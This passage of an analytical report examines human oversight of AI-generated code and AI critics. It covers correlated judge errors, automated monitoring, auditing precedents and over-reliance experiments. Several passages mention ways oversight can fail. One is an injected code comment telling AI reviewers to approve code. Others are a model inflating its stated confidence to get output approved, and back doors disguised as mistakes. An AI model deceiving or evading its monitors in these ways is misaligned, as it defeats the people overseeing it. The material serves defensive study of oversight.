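A change of capability made a large one. Errors of the leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open-weight models, which anyone can download. With the average accuracies that Hossain and colleagues report, the covariance formula given earlier yields rough estimates of how often pairs of judges would fail:

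| Pair of judges | Both wrong | Only one wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two leading models | 5.5% | 11% |
| One leading, one small model | 4.8% | 35% |
| Two small models | 16% | 36% |

The two leading models have strongly correlated errors, but they fail together far less often than two small models do. *Three Ceilings* (2026), an economics paper on AI in expert services, explains this by assuming that progress removes errors unique to one model faster than errors that models share, so the remaining errors are more alike even as the total falls. The table suggests that a weak model can be a slightly better second judge than another strong one. But the weak model disagrees with the strong one on about a third of the pairs, and someone has to settle those disagreements.

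Voting doesn't reliably settle disagreements between AI judges. Hossain and colleagues write in their introduction that mixing strong and weak judges gave the most accurate majority vote. But on RewardBench, their mixed panel of eleven scored 91.5%, lower than the 93.3% scored by the three leading models from different companies. The mixed panel came first on a second dataset, about the safety of responses, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

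Some of the measured overlap may also come from wrong labels in the answer key. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and two judges each make independent errors on 5% of pairs. Both judges will usually be marked wrong on the mislabeled pairs, which alone produces an apparent correlation of about 0.33 between their errors. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors hardly changed the correlation among their small models, but those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. Bad labels inflate the correlation much more when judges are accurate, so 0.56 could be a considerable overestimate.

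Even a different type of AI judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two judges of a cheaper, faster type and found that their errors were also correlated. It could not separate the effect of shared training from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters. Present evidence suggests that the bank can reduce the overlap in errors by testing candidate critics against its code-writing model, but that the company behind a critic doesn't reliably predict how much overlap there will be.

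### Influence

Even an assistant that is safe and makes quite different mistakes could leave the overseer with nothing to add. If an AI decides which changes the engineer reads, which lines she looks at and how the report describes them, its choices may determine her verdict.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this concern to people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. An agent produces plans and records faster than its user can read them, and it asks for her approval so often that she stops paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues criticize developers for building agents that present their work "on their own terms". A person who sees the agent's recommendation before forming her own view also tends to stay close to it.

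Mitchell and colleagues expect people to find it harder over time to review AI agents' work carefully. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at the work she must take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI and add a possible feedback loop: developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of the agent. If tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will lead the agent to produce more of it, which makes careful review harder still.

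This position paper draws on other people's studies and includes no experiment demonstrating the whole loop. It is also mainly about people supervising agents directly. A separate critic might weaken the agent's influence, for example by comparing the agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, a check that Mitchell and colleagues recommend. They accept that better tools are necessary but doubt they are enough, because a tired or unpractised person won't use an explanation well.

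Defenders of AI assistance can answer that human experts have always depended on advisers. A minister reads briefings that civil servants selected, and a surgeon relies on a radiologist's report. Nobody concludes that either lacks independent judgment. The comparison is fair up to a point, because officials have long needed others to select and frame information for them, and an overseer who insisted on seeing everything would get little done.

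But people who depend on advisers usually have other ways to detect bad advice. They can consult someone else, and human advisers seem to differ more than models do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify sentence pairs, for instance by whether one sentence followed from the other. Because the models made so many of the same mistakes, their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. Kohli puts the corresponding human figure at 4.0 to 5.8. The comparison somewhat favors people, since the answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and a mistake that most of them made would count as correct. Spiro's forecasting figures show a similar contrast.

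Unlike a minister's adviser, the critic also has no job to lose if it misleads someone. A human adviser may learn to please one superior, but a developer can train a model on the approvals of thousands of people, and any bad habit the model acquires will appear wherever customers use it. On the other hand, the bank can test a critic on a thousand planted bugs before relying on it, which a radiologist would not accept. The comparison with human advisers therefore justifies depending on an assistant only if the bank has substitutes for the checks on a human adviser, such as planted errors and occasional access to the full record.

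### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research its model, Claude, now carries out, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

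IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model then assigned the ratings.

All three objections apply to this figure. A reader who trusts the index has to trust Claude as a judge of Claude. The investigator and the rater may share mistaken ideas about what counts as leading a task, and the rater relied on the investigator's account of the work. Anthropic, which supplies both, has an interest in the result, but it is unclear in which direction, since a high figure may impress investors and alarm regulators. None of this shows that the figure is wrong. A constant bias in the rater would have distorted the February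 and August figures alike, so it probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

Asking people instead has its own problems. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the automated research section of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. It found that a survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. It would be better for outsiders to rate fifty randomly chosen categories of the index from the original records, without seeing Claude's ratings. That may become possible, since Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have.

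Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents also depends on AI selection. Mint reports that one system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000, reach people. Reviewing all 100,000 at five minutes each would take people more than 8,000 hours a week, so some selection is unavoidable. But like the reader of AI-selected records, they would have to sample the rest at random to learn what the selection missed.

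### Reducing independence and removing it

Critics of AI assistance sometimes go from saying that it reduces independence to saying that it ends independence. Whether the stronger claim is true depends on the kind of independence. Assistance by definition reduces independence of process, which means reaching a judgment without help, but how much depends on what the assistant supplies. It affects independence of interest, which means having no stake in the outcome, only if whoever supplies it has such a stake.

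For independence of error, the stronger claim has a precise meaning. The engineer's verdict adds nothing if, once the critic's report is known, it tells the bank nothing further about whether the code is sound. Put in symbols, with *V* for her verdict, *R* for the report and *T* for the true state of the code, this is

P(*V* | *R*, *T*) = P(*V* | *R*).

The equation would hold if she approved every clean report and rejected the rest. It would also hold if she rejected half of the clean reports at random, so for it to fail, her disagreements with the critic have to depend on the facts.

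The contractors who corrected CriticGPT's reviews and the participants who got GPT-3.5 to contradict itself met that standard to some degree. Using a model made their judgments less independent, but those judgments still contained information that the model's answers did not.

The bank could test its engineer by planting bugs that the critic is known to miss. Suppose she finds 80% of them when she reads alone. If she finds 40% when she also has the critic's clean report, assistance has halved her catch rate on the bugs where the bank most needs her. If she finds none, assistance has removed her contribution on those bugs, even if she keeps her formal authority.

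## Weighing independence against capability

An unaided reader who finds few bugs can still be worth employing if she finds some that the AI critic would have led her to miss. Whether she is worth employing depends on how often the critic fails and how much harm its failures do. Auditors and software engineers faced similar questions long before AI systems could review work.

### Precedents in auditing and software

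In accounting, DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined the quality of an audit as the probability, in the market's estimation, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. By the rules of probability,

P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report | discover).

An auditor who discovers 80% of breaches but reports only 60% of those she finds has a score of 48%. A less skilled auditor who discovers 50% and reports them all scores 50%. Skill mostly affects discovery, while a stake in the verdict mostly affects reporting, so the independence at issue here is independence of interest. The definition doesn't cover whether the auditor worked without help or whether her mistakes resemble anyone else's.

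*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains how DeAngelo thought an auditor could acquire such a stake. Auditing a client gets cheaper as the auditor learns its books, so firms competing for a new client bid less than the first year will cost them and make up the loss from later fees. The client can threaten to leave before the auditor earns those later profits, which gives it some power over the auditor. But an auditor caught covering up for one client may lose the others too. DeAngelo called the profits at risk a "collateral bond" and concluded that large firms, which have more to lose, would be more independent.

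Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown that auditing gets cheaper in this way. They also find the connection between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague. This second criticism matters for AI oversight because fear of losing customers can make an auditor report what it finds, and perhaps look harder, but can't supply missing skill. A company that sells an AI critic to a thousand banks has a large bond, which should discourage it from deliberately hiding bugs. But the bond doesn't help with bugs the critic can't detect, and it does little to prevent leniency too slight for customers to notice.

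*Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites a two-year randomised trial in which third-party environmental audits were more accurate when auditors were paid from a common pool instead of by the firms they audited.

Software engineers were more concerned with independence of error. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. The promised reliability depended on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption with the 27 programs mentioned earlier and reported the experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote the programs to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work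 with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

Individually, the versions were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two versions failed together. The test statistic that Knight and Leveson report implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so bad habits learned at one university don't explain them. One shared mistake was to forget one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line, when the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees. The most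 experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

The students' errors were therefore not independent, even though the students had worked independently. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the programs were short and that the result might not extend to other applications, and they did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some of its supporters attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

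Their own counts also show the value of a second check. On average, a version failed on about 700 of the million tests, while a pair of versions failed together on about 13. If failures had been independent, a pair would have failed together on fewer than one test. The theory was badly wrong, but comparing two versions would still have exposed about 98% of one version's failures. Engineers were already using such comparisons. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs diverged by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for traffic control around Gothenburg and switched the signals to red when they disagreed. Both systems could use disagreement as an alarm because stopping was safe.

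Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) bring these two lines of work together in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*. They consider a company that audits an AI agent using its own staff, a second agent and the provider's logs. They assume that nine in ten of the second agent's misses have a cause it shares with the first, and that the internal team reports a fault with probability 0.6. On those assumptions, the audit surfaces 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. The figure comes from assumed values, not measurements, but it illustrates how badly an audit can do when its auditors share the system's blind spots and hesitate to report.

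### How often the assistant may fail

Knight and Leveson compared programs of similar quality. An engineer with an AI critic and one without are not equally capable, so the bank has to compare a strong check that sometimes misleads with a weaker one that doesn't depend on the critic. The simple model below illustrates the choice with invented numbers.

We can divide the flaws into two groups. The assistant is sound on the first group, and an overseer who uses it catches a share *a* = 0.80 of those flaws. It fails or misleads her on the second, where she catches only *b* = 0.05. Without the assistant, she catches *u* = 0.20 of the flaws in either group. We set *b* below *u* to represent the worry about over-reliance. The second group makes up a share *q* of all flaws.

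The catch rate with assistance is (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*. This is higher than *u* when

*q* < (*a* − *u*) / (*a* − *b*) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

The assistant can fail on almost four flaws in five and still leave her better off. If she is a much better unaided reader, with *u* = 0.50, the break-even point falls to 0.40. Few people would expect a usable critic to fail that often, so assistance is clearly better if all flaws matter equally.

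But one undetected back door into the payment system may do more damage than a hundred rounding errors. Suppose that each flaw in the group where the assistant fails counts *w* times as much as one in the other group. Assistance then gains (1 − *q*)(*a* − *u*) on the ordinary flaws and loses *wq*(*u* − *b*) on the serious ones, so it is better only when

*q* < (*a* − *u*) / [(*a* − *u*) + *w*(*u* − *b*)].

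With *w* = 100 and *u* = 0.20, the limit is 0.60 / 15.60, or about 3.8%. Other weights give the following limits on how often the assistant may fail:

| Weight of a flaw the assistant fails on | Limit on *q* if *u* = 0.20 | Limit on *q* if *u* = 0.50 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 80% | 40% |
| 10 | 29% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 0.66% |
| 1,000 | 0.40% | 0.07% |

Two managers at the bank could accept the same catch rates and still disagree about the critic. One thinks it fails on 2% of flaws, the other on 10%. If the weight is 10, both should let the engineer use it. If the weight is 100, only the first should. A third manager who also believes the 2% figure but puts the weight at 1,000 should refuse. An experiment that measured only the average catch rate would do little to settle these disagreements. The average would be 78.5% if the first manager is right and 72.5% if the second is, and either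 result would look very good compared with 20%.

In much of the dispute over AI-assisted oversight, people who cite higher average accuracy and people who fear a rare disaster are using different values of *q* and *w*, so both may be right about the evidence they have in mind.

Defenders of assistance can fairly question a weight anywhere near 100, because the arithmetic doesn't show that the flaws the critic misses are the worst ones. If the critic misses bugs because it doesn't know an obscure software library, those bugs are probably no worse than average, and *w* is close to 1. A high weight requires some reason to expect the critic to miss the more harmful flaws. The obvious reason is that somebody is trying to get a flaw past it, either the overseen system or an outsider who has studied what the critic misses. A manager should use a high weight if they think this is likely, but not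 if they think the overseen system makes only honest mistakes.

### Using both checks

The bank doesn't have to rely on a single check. In *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, Krueger suggested deploying a system only if both unaided and AI-assisted human judges find it safe. He meant this to make AI more reliable at tasks that people feel competent to judge.

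Let one engineer review each change with the critic and another review it without, and let the bank block the change if either objects. Suppose that within each group of flaws their errors are independent. The combined catch rate is one minus the chance that both miss, which gives

1 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.84

where the assistant is sound, and

1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.24

where it fails. The unaided engineer adds four percentage points in the first case, where help was already working, and 19 in the second.

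She is useful in the second group even if her errors there aren't independent of the assisted engineer's. The combined catch rate would be 20% if she caught every flaw that the assisted engineer caught, and 25% if they never caught the same flaw. Almost all of the benefit comes from her own catch rate staying at 20% when the assistant's failure has lowered the assisted engineer's to 5%.

Adding the unassisted check raises more false alarms. If the assisted check wrongly flags 5% of sound changes and the unassisted check 10%, again independently, together they flag 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 14.5%. Suppose that a hundred of a thousand changes contain one flaw each, and that the assistant fails on five of those flaws. Assisted review alone catches about 76 flaws and raises 45 false alarms. With both checks, the bank catches 81 flaws and raises about 130 false alarms. Each extra catch brings about 18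 extra false alarms, so if all flaws are equally harmful, the unassisted check is worthwhile only when a missed flaw does more than 18 times the harm of a false alarm. If the five flaws on which the assistant fails are each a hundred times as harmful as the others, the unassisted check is worthwhile as long as missing an ordinary flaw is about as bad as a false alarm. Neither threshold includes the engineer's time.

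All of this assumes that the second engineer hasn't seen the first verdict. If she has seen it and repeats it half the time, the combined catch rate where the assistant fails drops from 24% to 14.5%. If she always repeats it, the bank still has two signatures on every approval, but the second adds nothing, and the catch rate is back to 5% where the assistant fails and 80% where it is sound.

She can learn the verdict without anyone telling her. To save time, the bank might send her only the changes that assisted review had passed, since the others are already blocked. But once she knows that rule, she knows that every change she receives has passed. In the example, filtering the changes this way would save about an eighth of her reading, which is too little to justify revealing the verdict. The bank could hide the verdict again by mixing in some changes that assisted review had flagged.

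A fair test also compares the proposal with other uses of the same hours. The bank could have the second engineer review the code with the critic too. If we generously assume that the two assisted engineers miss flaws independently of each other where the critic is sound, together they catch 96% of the flaws there. Where the critic fails, they still catch only 5%, because it misleads both in the same way. With *q* at 5% and equal weights, the two assisted engineers catch 91% of all flaws and the mixed pair catches 81%. The mixed pair becomes better only when *q* passes about 39%. With the weight at 100, it is better once *q* passes 0.63%.

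Ghanem and Al-Bander derive a general version of this limit. If some faults escape because of a component that every AI auditor shares, such as the underlying model, adding more auditors with that component can't reduce the escape rate below the component's failure rate. To get below that rate, the bank would need a checker without the component. A person qualifies, and another kind of software might too.

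### How far to trust the numbers

The bank would find *q* hard to measure. It could plant flaws in code and count how many the assisted engineer catches, but it couldn't tell whether she missed a flaw because the critic failed or because of an ordinary lapse. The average catch rate is 0.80 − 0.75*q*, or 80% if the critic never fails and about 77% if it fails at the 3.8% limit. Even if the bank knew *a* and *b* exactly, it would need roughly 750 planted flaws to tell those two rates apart with reasonable confidence. For the limit of 0.40%, which applies when the weight is 1,000, it would need nearly 70,000.

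Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separate versions fail independently, and that subjective arguments for this assumption are too weak to make it an axiom. The bank's problem is milder as long as the weight stays near 100. But its planted flaws test the critic only on flaws the testers can imagine, and a high weight reflects fear of flaws outside that test.

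Unaided reading can help here even when it catches few flaws. In the example of a thousand changes, assisted review misses 24 flaws. An engineer who reads the passed changes without help finds 20% of those flaws, or about five. Dividing five by 0.20 gives an estimate of 25, close to the actual 24, so the bank learns roughly how many flaws assisted review misses without finding them all. A random sample of the passed changes is enough for this estimate. The engineer has to keep in practice, though, because the estimate is only as accurate as the bank's knowledge of her catch rate.

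That catch rate may also be lower than 20% on the flaws the assistant misses, because some bugs are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that a human reviewer shares none of an AI system's components but may still miss the same difficult cases, and that an inventory of components will not reveal this overlap. Knight and Leveson suggest another possible reason for shared faults, that compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common misunderstandings behind. Code that reaches the engineer has usually been through such tests, so the flaws still in it may be the ones people tend to overlook.

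If she catches 10% of those flaws unaided instead of 20%, the limit on *q* at a weight of 100 rises from 3.8% to about 11%, and the two filters together catch 14.5% of them instead of 24%. If she catches only 5% unaided, she does no worse with the assistant than without it, no matter how often it fails or how serious its failures are.

How far her rate falls depends on why the assistant fails. She will probably struggle too if the code is simply difficult, but she may do as well as ever if the problem is specific to AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that an injection, a malicious instruction hidden in what an agent reads, tends to fool a monitor from the same model family as well. A code comment that tells AI reviewers to approve the code might get past a critic, but it would alarm a person who read it. A back door written to look like an innocent mistake is an intermediate case, since its author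 may have wanted to deceive people as well as machines.

An unassisted human check is therefore most useful, and a high weight on independence best justified, against manipulation of the AI assistant and faults in components that AI systems share. It helps much less when the work is simply hard to evaluate, which is what most people mean when they say that AI is outgrowing human review.

### When the bank has to choose

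The bank faces this trade-off when reviewers are scarce. If it has enough engineers to review each change once, it can give every change an assisted review, or give half of them both an assisted and an unaided review and leave the rest unread. The first plan catches 80% of the flaws on which the assistant is sound and 5% of the others, while the second catches 42% and 12%. Even with the weight at 100, the second plan is better only if *q* is above about 5%. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes people experimenting again with many versions of the same specification, because language models have made extra programs easy to produce, but the models have not made it easier to get extra hours of an engineer's unaided attention.

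The bank often knows in advance where a missed flaw would be worst, so a more sensible plan is to require both checks for changes to withdrawal permissions and accept assisted review alone for changes to the colour of a button. If a tenth of the changes need both checks, the second check adds about a tenth to the reviewing time. This works only if the dangerous flaws are in places that look dangerous, and someone who wanted to hide a flaw might put it in a change to a button. Having people review a small random sample of the other changes without AI help gives some protection against that.

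Harmful false alarms also force a choice between independence and capability. Turning railway signals red delays passengers but rarely hurts anyone. Blocking a software change is less reliably safe, because the change may be an urgent fix for a security hole that criminals are already using. If a false alarm leaves that hole open for another week, a rule that lets either reviewer block the change can do more harm than it prevents.

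When decisions are few and important, the bank can often have both independent judgment and AI assistance. It decides whether to adopt a new code-writing model perhaps once or twice a year, and a few extra weeks of unaided reading do little harm compared with a bad decision. A single engineer can also provide both checks by recording her own verdict before she opens the critic's report. If her first objection is enough to block a change, the two verdicts together catch at least as many bad changes as the better one alone. If she may withdraw the objection after reading the report, the bank gets fewer false alarms, but a misleading report can persuade her to drop a correct objection.

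Independence of interest rarely requires a loss of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors who are free of commercial influence and have deep expertise, and it suggests that organisations without enough expertise subcontract or form consortia. An outsider must learn the system, and if DeAngelo was right about learning, a company that keeps changing auditors to keep them independent will pay for that learning repeatedly. This drawback is mostly financial, though, and an outside auditor can still use the best AI assistant available, provided the developer under audit doesn't supply it.

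## What different kinds of AI help do to human judgment

How often an overseer repeats an AI assistant's mistakes depends partly on what the assistant shows her. If it gives her a list of web pages, she still has to work out what they imply, whereas she only has to agree with a verdict.

Forms of AI help differ in how strongly they lead the human judge. When she and the AI judge the same work separately and somebody combines the results afterwards, the AI's view can't influence hers. Search results lead her a little, because the AI's queries affect what she reads. Selected evidence leads her more, by narrowing her reading to a few passages that the AI considers relevant. Opposing arguments go further and push her towards conclusions, but in two directions at once. Reasoning for one side pushes her towards a single conclusion, even if she has to draw it herself. Showing her a verdict and the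 AI's confidence in it leads her most.

Experiments suggest that over-reliance is lower at the start of this scale than at the end, but they are less clear about whether it increases steadily in between.

### Asking people where the AI is unsure

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested most of these forms of help on the same task. Raters judged whether a single sentence from an answer by the Gemini model was accurate. The test set held 1,918 such sentences from answers to real users, and specially trained raters had supplied the correct labels.

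The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it fifty times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters, who were recruited online and could search the web but had no AI assistant, were right on 75.1%. The majority vote of the five or six people who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%. Judging by these averages, consulting the people seems unnecessary.

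But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored 60.5% and the majority vote scored 71.3%. The totals imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI scored about 92% and the people about 82%. (An appendix to the paper gives the people's overall score as 84.7%, not 80.6%, which would raise the 82% to 87%, still below the AI.) Both did worse on the sentences where the AI was less confident, but the people's accuracy fell much less.

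The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdict where it was confident and used the people's verdict on the other 280 sentences. The gain was

(280 / 1,918) × (0.713 − 0.605) = 0.016,

or 1.6 percentage points, which raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. In absolute terms, the combination made about 206 mistakes instead of 236. The people who removed those thirty mistakes were weaker than the AI overall and never saw its output.

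This fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues that combinations of people and AI do well where people outperform the AI. The DeepMind experiment adds a way to find such cases within a task at which the AI is better on average. The method works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people's errors don't simply follow the AI's.

This arrangement also means that people check only the sentences on which the AI is not confident. About 125 of its 236 mistakes were in sentences on which it was confident, so nobody would check those. That may be acceptable in ordinary fact-checking. It is harder to accept if the overseer fears a rare and serious flaw, since a model could deliberately report high confidence to get its output approved. As with other selection by AI, she would have to check a random sample of the sentences that were not selected.

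### Evidence against verdicts

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI fact-checker could help people with the sentences where its confidence was low. This might easily have backfired, since it was less accurate on those sentences than the people it was assisting. They divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

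| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI output | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 69% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| Two opposing reports | no clear change | no clear change | 65% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy. By that estimate, raters who saw the full report were right less than half the time on sentences where the AI was wrong, compared with 62% of the time for unaided raters. When the AI was right, the full report helped raters more than any other form of assistance. Adding the AI's stated confidence didn't prevent the over-reliance, even though that confidence was fairly accurate and was low where the AI was wrong.

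Selected evidence was the only form of help that raised overall accuracy by a statistically significant amount. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. Search results alone made little difference, although raters given only these spent longer on each sentence than any other group.

When the AI's verdict was wrong, raters who saw only the verdict did somewhat worse than unaided raters, but the difference could have been chance. When raters also saw either a confidence figure or the evidence and reasoning, the difference was too large to attribute to chance. A bare verdict may be easier to disregard than one with support, which is the opposite of what a designer might expect.

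The opposing reports, a simple form of debate, neither helped nor misled raters. Jain and colleagues suspect that many raters ignored them. The reports were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. In the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, the judges could rely only on the arguments, whereas these raters could also search the web. The result is therefore weak evidence against debate, but it suggests that an overseer with limited time may not read two long arguments carefully.

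The figures in the table also show when a full report would be better than evidence alone. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. If raters always behaved as they did here, the full report would give the higher accuracy when

0.86*s* + 0.45(1 − *s*) > 0.79*s* + 0.64(1 − *s*),

which is true when *s* is above about 73%. On the low-confidence sentences *s* was 60.5%, so evidence was better. On the confident ones it was about 92%, and there the full report would bring people to 83%. But simply accepting the AI's verdict would give 92%. On these numbers, the report that leads people most strongly is the best form of help only where the AI doesn't need them.

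That conclusion treats missed flaws and false alarms as equally bad, as the DeepMind scores do. Raters' scores fell by the same amount whether they accepted a false sentence or rejected a true one, so the experiment doesn't show how each form of help changed the share of false sentences they caught.

The study by Jain and colleagues also does not show that evidence is always safe. Software confirmed that the quotations came word for word from web pages, but the researchers sorted cases by whether the AI's final verdict was right, without checking whether the evidence was sound. As they acknowledge, when the AI reached a wrong verdict, it may still have found good quotations and reasoned badly about them. An assistant that picked only the quotations favouring a false claim might mislead people as much as a false verdict would.

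Raters with the full report relied on it too much despite repeated on-screen warnings that the AI's output could be misleading. The researchers also tested a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for raters who reached 80% accuracy. Unaided raters then did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67% against 61%), but raters with the full report still over-relied on it. If laziness were the main cause, the bonus would probably have helped more.

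### Practice

The researchers needed several ratings per sentence to combine evidence with routing, so they repeated the evidence experiment and let people from the earlier rounds take part again. The raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Using it for those sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% with unaided people.

The two-point improvement probably overstates how much the evidence helped. Many of the raters who produced the 91.3% had done the task before, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In a later wave, when raters in both conditions were practised, the evidence made almost no difference. Routing sentences to unaided people gave 90.3%, and routing them to people with evidence gave 90.5%.

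Practised raters who received the full report with its confidence figure did worse than those who received nothing. On the low-confidence sentences, they were individually right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for unaided raters. This is probably because skilled people lose more accuracy by following an assistant that is right only three times in five. Jain and colleagues conclude that designers will have to keep adjusting the help as people improve. The practised raters are probably the better comparison for the engineer at the bank, who reviews code for a living.

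The experiment is still only distantly comparable to reviewing code for safety. The raters were crowd workers with no training in fact-checking beyond a short tutorial, and each judged one sentence at a time. A quotation from a web page can often settle whether a sentence is true, but not whether four thousand lines of code are safe. For code, the closest equivalent might be a failing test or a list of the places where the new code changes an account balance. The fact-checker sometimes made mistakes, but nobody had trained it to get false sentences past the raters. The researchers had also chosen the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

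### Doctors with a failing assistant

Showing a judge the AI's evidence but not its conclusion protects her independent judgment. Alternatively, she can record her own verdict before seeing the AI's, as the bank's engineer could. Researchers call this second approach a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the AI.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 physicians, counting 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recordings of heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal. An AI system appeared to recommend an answer for each recording, but the researchers had edited the recommendations to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten, 60% in the second, 50% in the third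 and 0% in the last. Participants had read that the system was 96% accurate.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others listened, gave an answer, saw the recommendation and then answered again. The researchers predicted that the second group would be better at overriding the AI when it was wrong.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. From the second block on, they did better than the AI, so they were correcting some of its mistakes, but they did worse than people who hadn't yet seen its recommendation. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI first.

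That 12.5-point gap could be chance, because with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, its standard error is about seven points. The paper's statistically significant result was about how the two groups' scores changed over all four blocks, not about this gap. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that judging first protected these participants, but only weak reason to think it harmed them.

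The last block had a second fault. The researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had failed, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of the bad advice. It is also unusual for a system to be wrong every time, and someone who noticed the pattern could have scored 100% by doing the opposite of what it recommended.

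### Why judging first did not protect the final answer

The participants' independent first answers didn't get significantly worse as the AI deteriorated, but participants then gave some of those answers up. Recording an answer first protected that initial judgment but not the final answer, which the study scored.

Their confidence in those first answers did fall, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that people who had read about a 96% accurate system responded to disagreement by doubting themselves. The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time alone and that her errors are independent of the AI's. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the two disagree on

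0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.26,

or about a quarter of the recordings. When the AI is always wrong, they disagree whenever she is right, on 80% of them. Someone who takes the AI to be accurate will read this as a sudden run of mistakes on her own part.

The order of the steps may also have mattered. Participants who saw the AI's answer first listened to the heart recording afterward, before giving their own answer. Those who judged first saw the AI's answer after their initial verdict and could give their second without replaying the recording.

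Making a judgment before seeing AI advice has worked elsewhere. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups. For each classroom situation they were given, the trainees chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. Two groups received AI-written recommendations, half of which contained a plausible mistake, and one of these groups had to answer before seeing them.

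When the recommendation was misleading, trainees who had made their own judgment before seeing it ended with the right plan and reason 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who had seen it first. They also adopted the mistaken recommendation in full less often, in 26% of cases against 47%. The trainees who judged first were not significantly more or less accurate under bad advice than the third group, which had no AI. When the recommendation was good, the two AI groups scored 65% and 66%, but the study was too small to rule out a modest loss from judging first. Yan had not registered the analysis in advance.

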